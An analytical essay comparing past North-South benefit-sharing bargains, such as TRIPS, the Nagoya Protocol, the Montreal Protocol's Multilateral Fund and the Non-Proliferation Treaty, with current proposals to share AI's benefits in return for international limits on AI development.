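| Technology transfer under Article 66.2 | Yes, but only to offer incentives | No | Developed countries' governments | Delay in applying TRIPS, with no legal link to the promise | The same governments |
| Compulsory licensing after Doha | The right was, but nobody had to supply the drug | No | Nobody | The threat of a licence, given a willing supplier | The WTO for exports, researchers for the rest |
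| US trade agreements with TRIPS-plus rules | Yes | Yes, in tariff schedules | The United States | Little against new tariffs | Customs agencies |
| Nagoya Protocol contracts | Yes, as contracts | Case by case, with no minimum | Each user | Little once the sample had left | Users and governments, with many gaps |
| Hoodia agreement | Yes, as a contract | Yes, as a share of the CSIR's income | The CSIR | Very little | The two parties |
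| Cali Fund | No | Yes, at indicative rates | Larger companies in certain industries | Almost none over open data | The fund for payments, nobody for use |
| Influenza framework | Vaccine contracts were, but yearly payments carry no set penalty | Yes | Manufacturers the WHO can identify | Companies' need for new strains | The WHO |
| Pathogen-sharing annex | Not yet | Only for a pandemic emergency | "Participating manufacturers", still undefined | Sharing duties start only when the whole system does | Not settled |

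Rich countries largely kept their promise on textile quotas, and influenza companies have kept theirs on yearly payments. American trade agreements and compulsory licences delivered some of the promised benefits. The influenza vaccine promises and the pathogen annex are still untested. The remaining promises delivered little.

### Five explanations for weak delivery

The recipient's loss of leverage after signing explains much of what happened under the Nagoya Protocol, and it also fits the American trade agreements. Guatemala still has the data exclusivity rules it accepted in 2004, and two decades later it had to make further concessions over new tariffs.

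But developing countries had little leverage over textile quotas after 1994, and the quotas still ended on time. The least developed countries kept some leverage because they could delay applying TRIPS, yet they received hardly any technology in return. Leverage probably works better when it bears directly on the promised benefit, as with the WHO's supply of new strains but not with delays in applying TRIPS. Hoodia fits this pattern only in part, because the San had given up most of their bargaining power, but more leverage would not have earned them royalties on a product that nobody sold.

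Vague wording best explains why Article 66.2 delivered little, and it also fits the record of the promises on farm trade and the Nagoya Protocol's "fair and equitable" sharing. In none of the nine cases did a vague duty lead to generous delivery. But exact wording was not enough either. The Hoodia agreement and the Cali Fund both set percentages, and neither produced much money. Vagueness can also help the weaker side. TRIPS does not say what royalty is "adequate" for a compulsory licence, so Brazil could pay Merck 1.5 percent of the generic's price. Vague terms favour the party that applies them, and in most of these bargains that was the richer one.

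The lack of a named payer best explains the Cali Fund's record, since no particular company has to contribute. The WTO's export system for medicines had a similar gap, because no manufacturer had to supply the drug. Nagoya contracts do not fit this explanation, because each one names the user who owes the benefits. Article 66.2 does not fit well either, since it puts the duty on governments. Textile quotas and influenza payments had identifiable payers, but several of the failures did too.

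Some recipients got little because their resource earned little. This was true of hoodia and of most Nagoya samples, which never lead to a product. It cannot explain why the Cali Fund had collected only $7,085, because the industries that use sequence data are very large. It does not apply to TRIPS either, since drug companies would hardly have lobbied so hard for patents in Brazil and India if those patents had been worthless to them.

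Differences in capacity help explain which countries collected benefits, but explain less well how much there was to collect. They fit India's lead in Nagoya payments and Brazil's and Thailand's success with drug licences. But the WHO collects influenza money for countries that could never have collected it themselves. The Cali Fund also collects centrally, though this has not helped it because payment is voluntary.

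The failures therefore have no single cause. In the successful cases, the payers were identifiable, the amounts were fixed, and the payers had a lot to lose by refusing.

### Cases chosen because they disappointed

A sceptic could object that these nine cases were chosen because they disappointed people. That would be a serious flaw, because if every case is a failure, anything they share will look like a cause of failure, even if successful agreements share it too.

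The textile quotas and the influenza payments partly answer this, but most of the nine cases are well known because recipients complained about them. Two other regimes, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, provide a better check because each asked countries to accept a restriction and promised help in return. They are not a random sample either, since the Montreal Protocol is famous because it worked.

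### The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, most importantly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, but most of the large ones stayed out. By 1989 the only developing countries with major CFC use to have joined were Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela, according to *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000). An estimate from the time suggested that China and India alone would account for a third of the world's CFC consumption by 2008, so rich countries could not protect the ozone layer without them.

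In 1990 governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. China joined the Montreal Protocol almost immediately, and India followed in 1992. *Article 10* of the treaty, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, requires the financial mechanism to "meet all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries' compliance. Developed countries contribute on the same scale as their United Nations dues, and the money must be additional to other aid.

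An incremental cost is the extra expense of giving up a chemical, minus any savings from the change. If a refrigerator factory must spend $700,000 on new equipment, a patent licence and training, and the new process saves it $200,000, its incremental cost is $500,000. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* includes all three expenses, along with research to adapt technology to local conditions and the early closure of plants. A company that needs a patented process can therefore get a grant to buy the rights. Nobody offered developing countries such grants under TRIPS.

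The Fund limits how much a factory can claim. The current limits apply to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs and that governments added to the Protocol in 2016. For domestic refrigeration, UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) gives a normal limit of $13.76 per kilogram, so a factory that used 40 tonnes could receive about $550,000. For plants that make the chemicals, the Fund can also cover lost profits and compensation for displaced workers.

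A cost counts as "agreed" only if an executive committee accepts it. Developing and developed countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee, and if members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a majority of each group. *Financing environmental policies in the South* calls this equality "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations". The process can also be slow. The committee began discussing the cost rules for HFCs in 2017 and agreed on most of them only in December 2024.

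Every three years an expert panel estimates how much developing countries will need, and then governments negotiate a budget. The budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and $965 million for 2024 to 2026, according to the Multilateral Fund. These budgets can include money carried over from earlier rounds, so adding them up would count some of it twice. From 1991 to 2025, governments pledged a total of $5.14 billion, and the Fund approved $4.49 billion and paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The payments average about $111 million a year, or around 20 times what countries have reported receiving under the Nagoya Protocol.

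New contributions fell by almost a third in the latest round. The panel had estimated needs of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, and the Ozone Secretariat reports that only $360 million of this was new money. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* sets out new contributions of about $526 million for the previous round.

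Slow spending may explain some of the fall, since the other $335 million was carried over. The campaign group EIA (2025) had already criticised the Fund for leaving much of its budget unspent. Some donors may also be less committed than the treaty's wording suggests. EnviroNews Nigeria reports that in the final hours of the 2023 talks, some delegations questioned whether contributions were binding.

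Payment and compliance depend on each other. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, developing countries' ability to meet their obligations "will depend upon" the delivery of finance and technology. A country that has taken all practicable steps can give notice that it cannot comply because the help was inadequate. The other governments must then consider its case at their next meeting, and nobody can start the non-compliance procedure against it until they do. The Fund also has leverage because it pays for national plans in instalments. A country must report how it used the last instalment, and independent reviewers check whether it met its targets.

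The Multilateral Fund reports that developing countries have completely phased out CFCs and several other groups of ozone-depleting chemicals, although DeSombre worried in 2000 that large developing countries might still refuse to give up such chemicals. MOPAN's *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2020), an assessment by a network of donor governments, found that the Fund had achieved or was on track to achieve the vast majority of its targets. It also found the Fund's own evaluations too uncritical, and noted large unexplained emissions of one CFC, which suggested that some producers were cheating.

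The HFC record is too short to judge. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all countries have met their first targets, but for most developing countries the first target was only a freeze.

The Fund does well on all five questions in the table. It also paid for national ozone offices and trained customs officers, treating weak capacity as a need to finance rather than an excuse for delivering less. By contrast, Finger and Schuler roughly estimated that implementing three of the Uruguay Round agreements would cost $150 million per country, and nobody had agreed to cover that cost.

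But the Fund reimbursed expenses rather than sharing anyone's profits, so a country that received every dollar it was due might only break even. Funding also depended on the quantity of chemicals involved rather than on need. Countries that used small amounts received approval for about $350 million, or 8 percent of the total.

Other conditions were unusually favourable. DeSombre notes that the Protocol dealt with a specific set of man-made chemicals, and that some of their producers also developed the substitutes, so they could gain from a worldwide switch. Members could trade the restricted chemicals only with each other, which gave countries that had to import them a strong reason to join. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, also credits the Fund with much of the Protocol's success but warns against copying it elsewhere.

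Rich countries paid partly to protect themselves, since CFCs from a factory in India would thin the ozone layer over Europe too. Influenza companies have a similar interest in better laboratories abroad. Rich countries had much less to lose if technology never reached the least developed countries, and cosmetics companies lose nothing when the Cali Fund is empty. Whether the payer also gains when the promised benefits are delivered may matter as much as any of the five explanations.

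### Nuclear help under Article IV

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires most of its members to give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Members "in a position to do so" must also help other countries, especially poorer ones, develop peaceful nuclear energy.

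This commitment resembles Article 66.2 of TRIPS much more than it resembles the Multilateral Fund. It sets no amount or deadline and does not list the countries that must help, so nobody can calculate a shortfall. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also carries out the inspections, runs a large technical cooperation programme in fields such as cancer treatment and farming. The programme relies heavily on voluntary contributions. Developing countries have long complained that export controls keep more advanced technology from them. Suppliers reply that some of this technology, such as equipment for enriching uranium, can also help a country make a bomb.

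*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five security agreements and concluded that such agreements use benefits, such as the IAEA's support for peaceful nuclear energy, to encourage countries to take part. Its case studies are evidence that governments offer help as an incentive, but they don't show that the incentive worked, because they cover each agreement's purpose, powers, governance and violations rather than why particular countries joined.

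There are reasons to doubt that it was decisive. The IAEA began work in 1957, eleven years before the treaty, and its technical cooperation is open to all its members, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty. Countries also had security reasons to join, such as discouraging their neighbours from building bombs. From 1992, access to reactors and fuel gave them a stronger material incentive, because the main suppliers agreed to sell only to countries that accepted inspections of all their nuclear facilities. In practice, this favoured treaty members until the suppliers exempted India in 2008.

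Nearly every country has joined the treaty despite the vague promise in Article IV. High membership is therefore poor evidence that members received a benefit, or that they accepted the restriction because of it.

In 2015 Iran made a much more specific bargain with six powers, agreeing to limit its nuclear programme and allow extensive inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Wasil and colleagues describe how Iran kept complying at first, as IAEA reports confirmed, and then reduced its compliance as the sanctions intensified. Iran still had considerable leverage because it could expand its programme again, but using that leverage did not bring back the sanctions relief. Although inspectors could check whether Iran was complying, no comparable body could make the United States keep its commitments.

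### What so few cases can show

Precise wording does not guarantee payment. The Hoodia agreement was a binding contract with exact percentages, yet it paid almost nothing. Rich countries do sometimes keep their promises after the recipient has signed, as when they ended the textile quotas ten years after getting what they wanted.

It is much harder to say how much each condition matters, because there are only nine cases for five explanations and the conditions tend to occur together. For example, influenza companies are few, easy to identify and constantly in need of new strains. No otherwise similar case lacks just one of these features, so the comparison cannot show which one made the companies pay.

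The nine cases are also related, so counting them as separate tests would exaggerate the evidence. Four concern TRIPS or stricter rules built on it. Negotiators designed the Cali Fund partly to avoid the Nagoya Protocol's problems, and the pathogen annex borrows from the influenza framework.

Comparing promises with delivery also does not show whether countries would have been better off without the agreement. Rich countries kept their promise on textiles, but India might still have preferred to keep its old patent law. Refusing TRIPS, though, might have brought more American tariffs. Hémous and colleagues' model, in which WTO membership is beneficial overall, cannot establish how the United States would have responded.

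The Nagoya Protocol's $53 million looks better when judged against the relevant alternative, in which collectors often paid nothing. But some research projects might have gone ahead under simpler rules, and nobody has counted them. Donors might have paid for some of the same laboratories without the influenza framework. Article 66.2 probably made the least difference, judging by Moon's findings.

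Even the Multilateral Fund has no clear baseline for what would have happened without it. As manufacturers in rich countries stopped making CFCs and the equipment that used them, many factories in developing countries would probably have had to switch to alternatives eventually, at their own expense. Where that is true, the grants did less for the ozone layer but were worth more to the recipients, because they covered a cost the factories would have had to pay anyway.

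## Promises to share the benefits of AI, tested against the record

Most promises to share the benefits of AI state a generous aim but no amount, deadline or named payer. That makes them more like Article 66.2 of TRIPS than the Multilateral Fund. A few proposals go further and would give AI systems or money to countries that accept limits on AI, a bargain like those over patents and ozone-depleting chemicals.

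*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three forms of benefit: resources for building AI (such as chips, data and training for engineers), access to finished AI systems, and financial proceeds.

### What companies and governments have offered

Companies have made the broadest promises. Dennis and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2018 charter, whose first principle is "broadly distributed benefits", and Google DeepMind's stated mission to ensure that AI benefits everyone. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, set OpenAI the goal of giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Altman and Pachocki also write that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity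 AI creates, but such an opportunity could be worth nothing. They do not say when people would get these systems or who would pay for the computers to run them.

OpenAI has also reserved the right to change its published principles, promising only to be transparent about when, how and why it does so. It says it can imagine having to trade off some of people's empowerment in future. That is reasonable for a company facing so much uncertainty, but a government could not safely give anything up in reliance on these principles.

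Governments have offered less, though in more concrete terms. The United States pledged $100 million in 2024 for training and wider access to AI in developing countries, and China has promised to support AI infrastructure there. The UN's AI Advisory Body recommended a global fund for AI, also in 2024, but it cannot require anyone to contribute. These offers look more like development aid than compensation for accepting a restriction.

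Two other proposals come much closer to a bargain. In "Chips for Peace", the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe outlines a coalition, probably led by the United States, whose members would regulate AI at home and stop dangerous systems from spreading. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on using benefits to win international agreements, explains that members would share benefits to "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation".

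Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed something similar in a July 2026 newspaper article. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he wants a US-led forum that sets safety standards and offers the technology to countries and companies that join and "follow the rules". InternetUA's *OpenAI обговорює передачу 5% компанії уряду США* (2026) describes a certification scheme in which countries would accept common rules, their companies would be checked regularly, and access to the most powerful models would depend on compliance. This is probably the clearest offer of 2026 to provide access to AI in return for limits on it, but the article does not bind even OpenAI.

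OpenAI's later proposals deal more with standards than with what other countries would get. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, lists delivering the benefits of scientific progress and economic growth among the company's goals. In November, *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) explains that AI labs would agree on the limits and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Her summary mentions no money, technology or access for other countries.

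That omission is understandable, because the limits would apply to labs and most countries have no leading lab. But OpenAI writes that countries have "a growing stake in developing the most capable systems". A government that hoped to build its own would want to know what it would get in return for stopping at a limit that American companies had chosen.

Treaty proposals tend to be much more exact about the restrictions than about the benefits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals that would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Most specify a threshold, though the thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. An inspector could in principle establish that a country had exceeded 10²⁴ operations, but not that it had received too few "broadly distributed benefits", because that phrase doesn't specify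 an amount.

The table puts the five questions from the earlier cases to each form of benefit, as the proposals stood in late 2026.

| Question | Resources | Access to AI systems | Financial proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | Only under a specific contract or treaty | Usually only under the company's terms of service | A windfall clause would be, but no leading company has one |
| Is it quantified? | Easily, in chips or money | Seldom, beyond a price or usage limit | Yes in a windfall clause, seldom elsewhere |
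| Who has to pay? | Governments, donors, or chip and cloud companies | The AI company, or a government that subsidises it | AI companies or taxpayers |
| What leverage do recipients keep? | Some, once they hold the chips | Very little | Little until the money arrives |
| Who measures delivery? | Recipients can count chips | The company, which holds the usage records | Auditors, if the company opens its accounts |

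### Chips, data and training

Dennis and colleagues describe two ways to share computing power. Governments could build a shared pool for researchers from poorer countries, much as European states jointly fund particle physics at CERN. They could also subsidise particular developers by helping them buy chips or paying for cloud computing.

A government with 10,000 chips in its own data centre can keep using them after the supplier changes its mind, although it will eventually need repairs and replacements, whereas cloud time ends when the supplier closes the account. But this also makes chips risky to share, because a recipient could resell them or use them to train a system that helps someone design a biological weapon, and the supplier would have no easy way to get them back.

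Better technical controls could reduce this risk. Cloud companies could check what kind of work their customers are running, and future chips might be built to allow only certain uses. But these controls would also make it easier for the supplier to break its promise, because a company in California could use them to switch off a chip in Kenya without good reason.

Chips alone would achieve little in many countries, because using them also requires electricity, data and skilled people. Only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. In 2022, about a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India reportedly stayed there. Rich countries cited weak capacity to explain poor results under Article 66.2, and a chip supplier could do the same unless the agreement also funded networks and training.

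The leading states have so far done more to restrict chips than to share them. The United States limits exports of the most advanced chips, mainly to slow China. The US Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, approved about $8 million for AI purchases between January 2020 and September 2023.

### Access through a company's servers

When someone in Nairobi uses a leading American model, the model runs in a data centre and only the answer comes back. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, stay on the company's machines, so the company can close an account at any time. It can also block certain answers, slow the model down or provide one that is a few generations old, all of which *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests as ways for the United States to share AI without losing its lead.

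A country that receives a model's weights can copy them and run the model on its own computers for as long as it likes, so a recipient worried about broken promises has good reason to prefer the weights to access through the supplier's servers. But nobody can recall the weights if a safety problem appears, and a skilled user can often remove the safeguards, which is why a supplier worried about misuse has good reason to offer only server access.

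Access to AI can depend heavily on the supplier. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model only to organisations it had selected, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. They were to use it to secure their own software. This was probably a sensible precaution, but no agreement gave other countries a say in which hospitals or banks got the model first.

SiliconANGLE reports that in June a US Commerce Department order restricting foreign access briefly forced Anthropic to pull two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored Fable 5 around the start of July. Even a company that wants to serve foreign users cannot do so against its own government's orders. Vaccine buyers faced the same problem in 2021, when India stopped its manufacturers from exporting doses that other countries were counting on.

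Price can keep people out too. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate monthly use of a leading model through Anthropic's developer service cost about $18 in early 2025. That was roughly 9 percent of monthly output per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. Prices for a given level of ability have been falling quickly, so these figures are a better guide to the cost of keeping up with the newest models than to what an older model costs today. A promise of access would matter most for the newest models.

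### The windfall clause

The most specific proposal for sharing money is the windfall clause, a commitment by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggests a schedule that works like income tax, with higher rates on higher slices of profit. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of gross world product (the world's total annual output), 1 percent on the slice from there to 1 percent of gross world product, 20 percent on the slice from there to 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that.

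Suppose the world economy produces $100 trillion a year and one company makes a profit of $2 trillion.

| Slice of profit | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First $100 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Next $900 billion | 1% | $9 billion |
| Remaining $1 trillion | 20% | $200 billion |
| Total | 10.45% on average | $209 billion |

A payment of $209 billion would be about as much as rich countries gave in official aid in 2024. But a company with a profit of $500 billion, far more than any company has ever made in a year, would owe only $4 billion. The payment also depends on how many companies share the market. If two companies each made $1 trillion, they would owe $18 billion between them, compared with the $209 billion that one company would owe on the same total profit. The clause would therefore raise very little if competition kept AI profits spread across companies, even if AI made the industry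 extremely rich.

A company might sign such a clause because the expected cost is small. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company with a 1 percent chance of making $5 trillion a year from 2060. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year. After allowing for the long wait and the 99 percent chance of owing nothing, they estimate the total cost of signing at about $650 million, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

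Influenza vaccine makers had a similar reason to promise doses for a pandemic that might never come. The windfall clause has the same weakness as those promises, because a company would have the most to gain from evading it when the payment came due. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that companies might use loopholes or creative accounting, and that careful drafting cannot stop a company determined to ignore its commitments. A company could also book its profits in a subsidiary that had not signed. How much a contract pays depends heavily on whose income it counts. The San's share of Hoodia royalties, for example, came only from the CSIR's income.

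Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) are more optimistic in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. In their mathematical model of companies competing to build very powerful AI, companies often gain by joining a windfall clause, and they join more often when the competition is more dangerous. They rarely want to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals are. These results are a good answer to the objection that no company would ever sign, but learning that a rival is ahead tests a company's commitment much less than having to hand over $209 billion would.

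The one real test of a related idea came from OpenAI, which originally capped investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit. It removed the cap in a 2025 restructuring because the cap made it harder to raise money, and the nonprofit received about 26 percent of the company instead. That stake could be worth a great deal, and sooner than a share of profits above a very high cap. But the company gave up the original commitment long before it came close to costing investors anything.

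Even a company that honoured a windfall clause might send poorer countries very little, because the proposal only requires the money to benefit humanity broadly, and retraining office workers in Ohio could qualify. More recent plans openly aim to share the proceeds within one country. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers policy ideas to "share prosperity". Brave New Coin describes the main one as a public fund that would give every American citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. A Filipino call-centre worker who lost a job to an American model would have no claim on that fund. Governments could instead tax AI profits and raise their aid budgets, but in 2023 only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's target of 0.7 percent of national income for aid.

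### How AI differs from patents, plants and viruses

AI may reach poorer countries even if no one promises to share it. Under TRIPS, a patent could keep a cheap copy of a drug off the market for years, and COVID-19 vaccines were scarce because manufacturing capacity was limited. Software is far easier to distribute. The main chatbots were already available in most countries by early 2025, and people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's free Llama 2 model. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach the capabilities of today's best models and "become broadly available". If so, breaking a promise to share AI would do much less harm than breaking a promise to supply vaccines.

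This argument is strongest for ordinary uses such as translation, tutoring and programming, and weaker for the most capable models, which companies and governments have the most reason to restrict. By the time everyone has today's best models, they will be old technology, and even a free model needs expensive computers to run at scale.

A treaty that stopped dangerous capabilities from spreading would probably restrict open models, which are the easiest way for a poor country to get advanced AI without permission. A government that accepted such a treaty would depend more on promised access. It would be unfair to ask it to give up open models by arguing that markets will provide AI anyway.

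Another difference is bargaining power. Indonesia could withhold virus samples that vaccine makers needed, but most countries without advanced AI industries supply nothing they could withhold to stop AI development. Exceptions include Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which the United States relies on for parts of the chip supply chain. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) suggests that India could use its position as OpenAI's second-largest market to demand better terms, perhaps on behalf of other countries too.

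The main thing most other governments can offer is their agreement to the limits. China and India were in this position over CFCs in 1990, and got the Multilateral Fund partly because they could have undone everyone else's efforts by staying out. Malawi could not do the same with AI today, so leading states have little reason to pay for its agreement. This may change. Scholefield and colleagues note that treaty proposals plan to revise their thresholds regularly, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a given model. As dangerous systems become cheaper to build, more countries will be able to build them or host someone who does, and their agreement will become more valuable. Countries that give up that option early may therefore get less for it than if they had waited.

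The most worrying difference with AI is that a leading state might eventually be able to break its promises with almost no consequences. Under the earlier regimes, those who owed benefits remained vulnerable in some way. Even the United States had to pay Brazil's cotton growers after losing a WTO case. *Sharing the AI Windfall* raises the possibility that very advanced AI could give one country so much wealth and military strength that no sanction or lost alliance would matter to it. The essay calls its examples speculative, but even if they are wrong, other governments that believe the leader will soon be able to ignore its promises may refuse a deal that would have been good for everyone.

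### Fair inducement or pressure

Supporters of benefit-sharing can make a good case for tying it to limits on AI. Every country would gain if all of them avoided dangerous AI, but each has a reason to leave the restraint to others. Sharing benefits with countries that accept limits can give them a reason to take part. A country that expects a share also loses less if another country builds powerful AI first, so if it is behind, it has less reason to cut corners on safety to catch up.

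There is also a moral argument that does not depend on anyone accepting limits. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They compare obstetric forceps with the three-point seat belt. The Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons, developed the forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than a century, while mothers and babies died in births they might have survived with forceps. Volvo developed the seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the patent for free.

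This argument supports sharing but makes the bargain harder to defend. If people in Malawi already have a claim to benefit from AI, then a leading state that withholds it until their government accepts limits is demanding something in return for what it already owes them. One answer is to give some benefits unconditionally, such as medical and farming tools, and attach conditions only to systems that could cause serious harm. The danger can justify those conditions regardless of what the recipient is owed.

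Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing AI technology could bring a lagging country close enough to the leader that it decides to race after all. A supplier could also insist that recipients use only its own cloud services or stop developing rival models, they write. If the supplier later withdrew the benefits, a country that had planned around them could be more vulnerable than if it had never received them. Wiaterek and Snoeij add that "sharing" may resemble dependency, and that past benefit-sharing has rarely reduced imbalances of power.

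Whether an offer is coercive depends largely on what happens to a country that refuses. If Kenya turned down extra chips and kept everything it already had, it would lose only an opportunity. If it lost access to models that its banks and hospitals already used, its position would resemble Brazil's in the 1980s, when the United States threatened Brazilian exports. Altman's forum could work either way. American companies already sell their models almost everywhere, so reserving the best ones for members might turn something countries could buy into a reward for obedience. The forum would be easier to defend if it offered members more than the market did and left existing access alone.

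### Ways to make the promises more credible

The simplest remedy is to pay in advance. A country could receive laboratories, training and electricity supplies before its obligations began. Companies that make influenza products already pay for preparedness every year without waiting for a pandemic. The payer then bears the risk that the recipient will take the money and ignore the limits. Paying in instalments, as the Multilateral Fund does, would reduce that risk.

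Escrow is another possibility, which *Sharing the AI Windfall* mentions as a way to make breaking an agreement expensive. A leading state might deposit $50 billion with a neutral body, which would pay the money to other members if the state cut off the access it had promised. None of the nine earlier cases used escrow, but governments have used it elsewhere. Under the 1981 Algiers Accords, the United States moved frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England, and Algeria's central bank released them once Iran had freed its American hostages. Escrow works better for money than for AI itself, since a neutral body that held a model's weights would become a target for thieves. It would also fail to deter a state powerful enough to accept the loss of $50 billion.

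Both sides could also meet their obligations in small, reversible steps. In the essay's example, China pauses its most advanced AI work without dismantling it, so that it can restart if the United States breaks the deal. Developing countries could do the same, with each limit taking effect only after the matching benefit arrives. The Montreal Protocol comes close to this, because it recognises that developing countries' compliance depends on the help they receive. But the textile quotas show that a phased schedule can still leave most of the benefit until the end.

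Reversible steps still offer only limited protection, as Iran found after the United States left their nuclear deal. A country that pauses AI development for five years may also fall so far behind its rivals that threatening to restart would put little pressure on them.

The most demanding remedy is to share control. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes between benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, and power-sharing, which significantly strengthens the recipient relative to the provider. Monitored use of a model is benefit-sharing, while unmonitored use of the best models, or a real vote on whether to release them, would be power-sharing. The essay argues that a country like China might not give up its own advanced AI programme for anything less than power-sharing, because the United States could withdraw ordinary benefits at any time.

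Sharing benefits is hard to separate from sharing power in practice, as the essay acknowledges. A benefit that nobody can take away, such as a stock of chips, a set of model weights or a large sum of money, also gives its owner some power. A leading state that insists on sharing benefits but not power is therefore likely to offer things it can withdraw, which other countries have good reason to value less.

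A fund for AI profits could fairly easily copy the Multilateral Fund's evenly split committee, which shares control of money. Countries have been much less successful at sharing control of a decisive technology. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms and the two countries built their own arsenals.

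Scholefield and colleagues describe some treaty proposals under which only a joint international laboratory could develop AI models above a certain threshold. Member countries would own part of the most advanced systems, so they would not have to rely on another government to share them. They would still have to decide where to put the computers, and the host country could seize the laboratory if it decided that the technology was worth more than the agreement.
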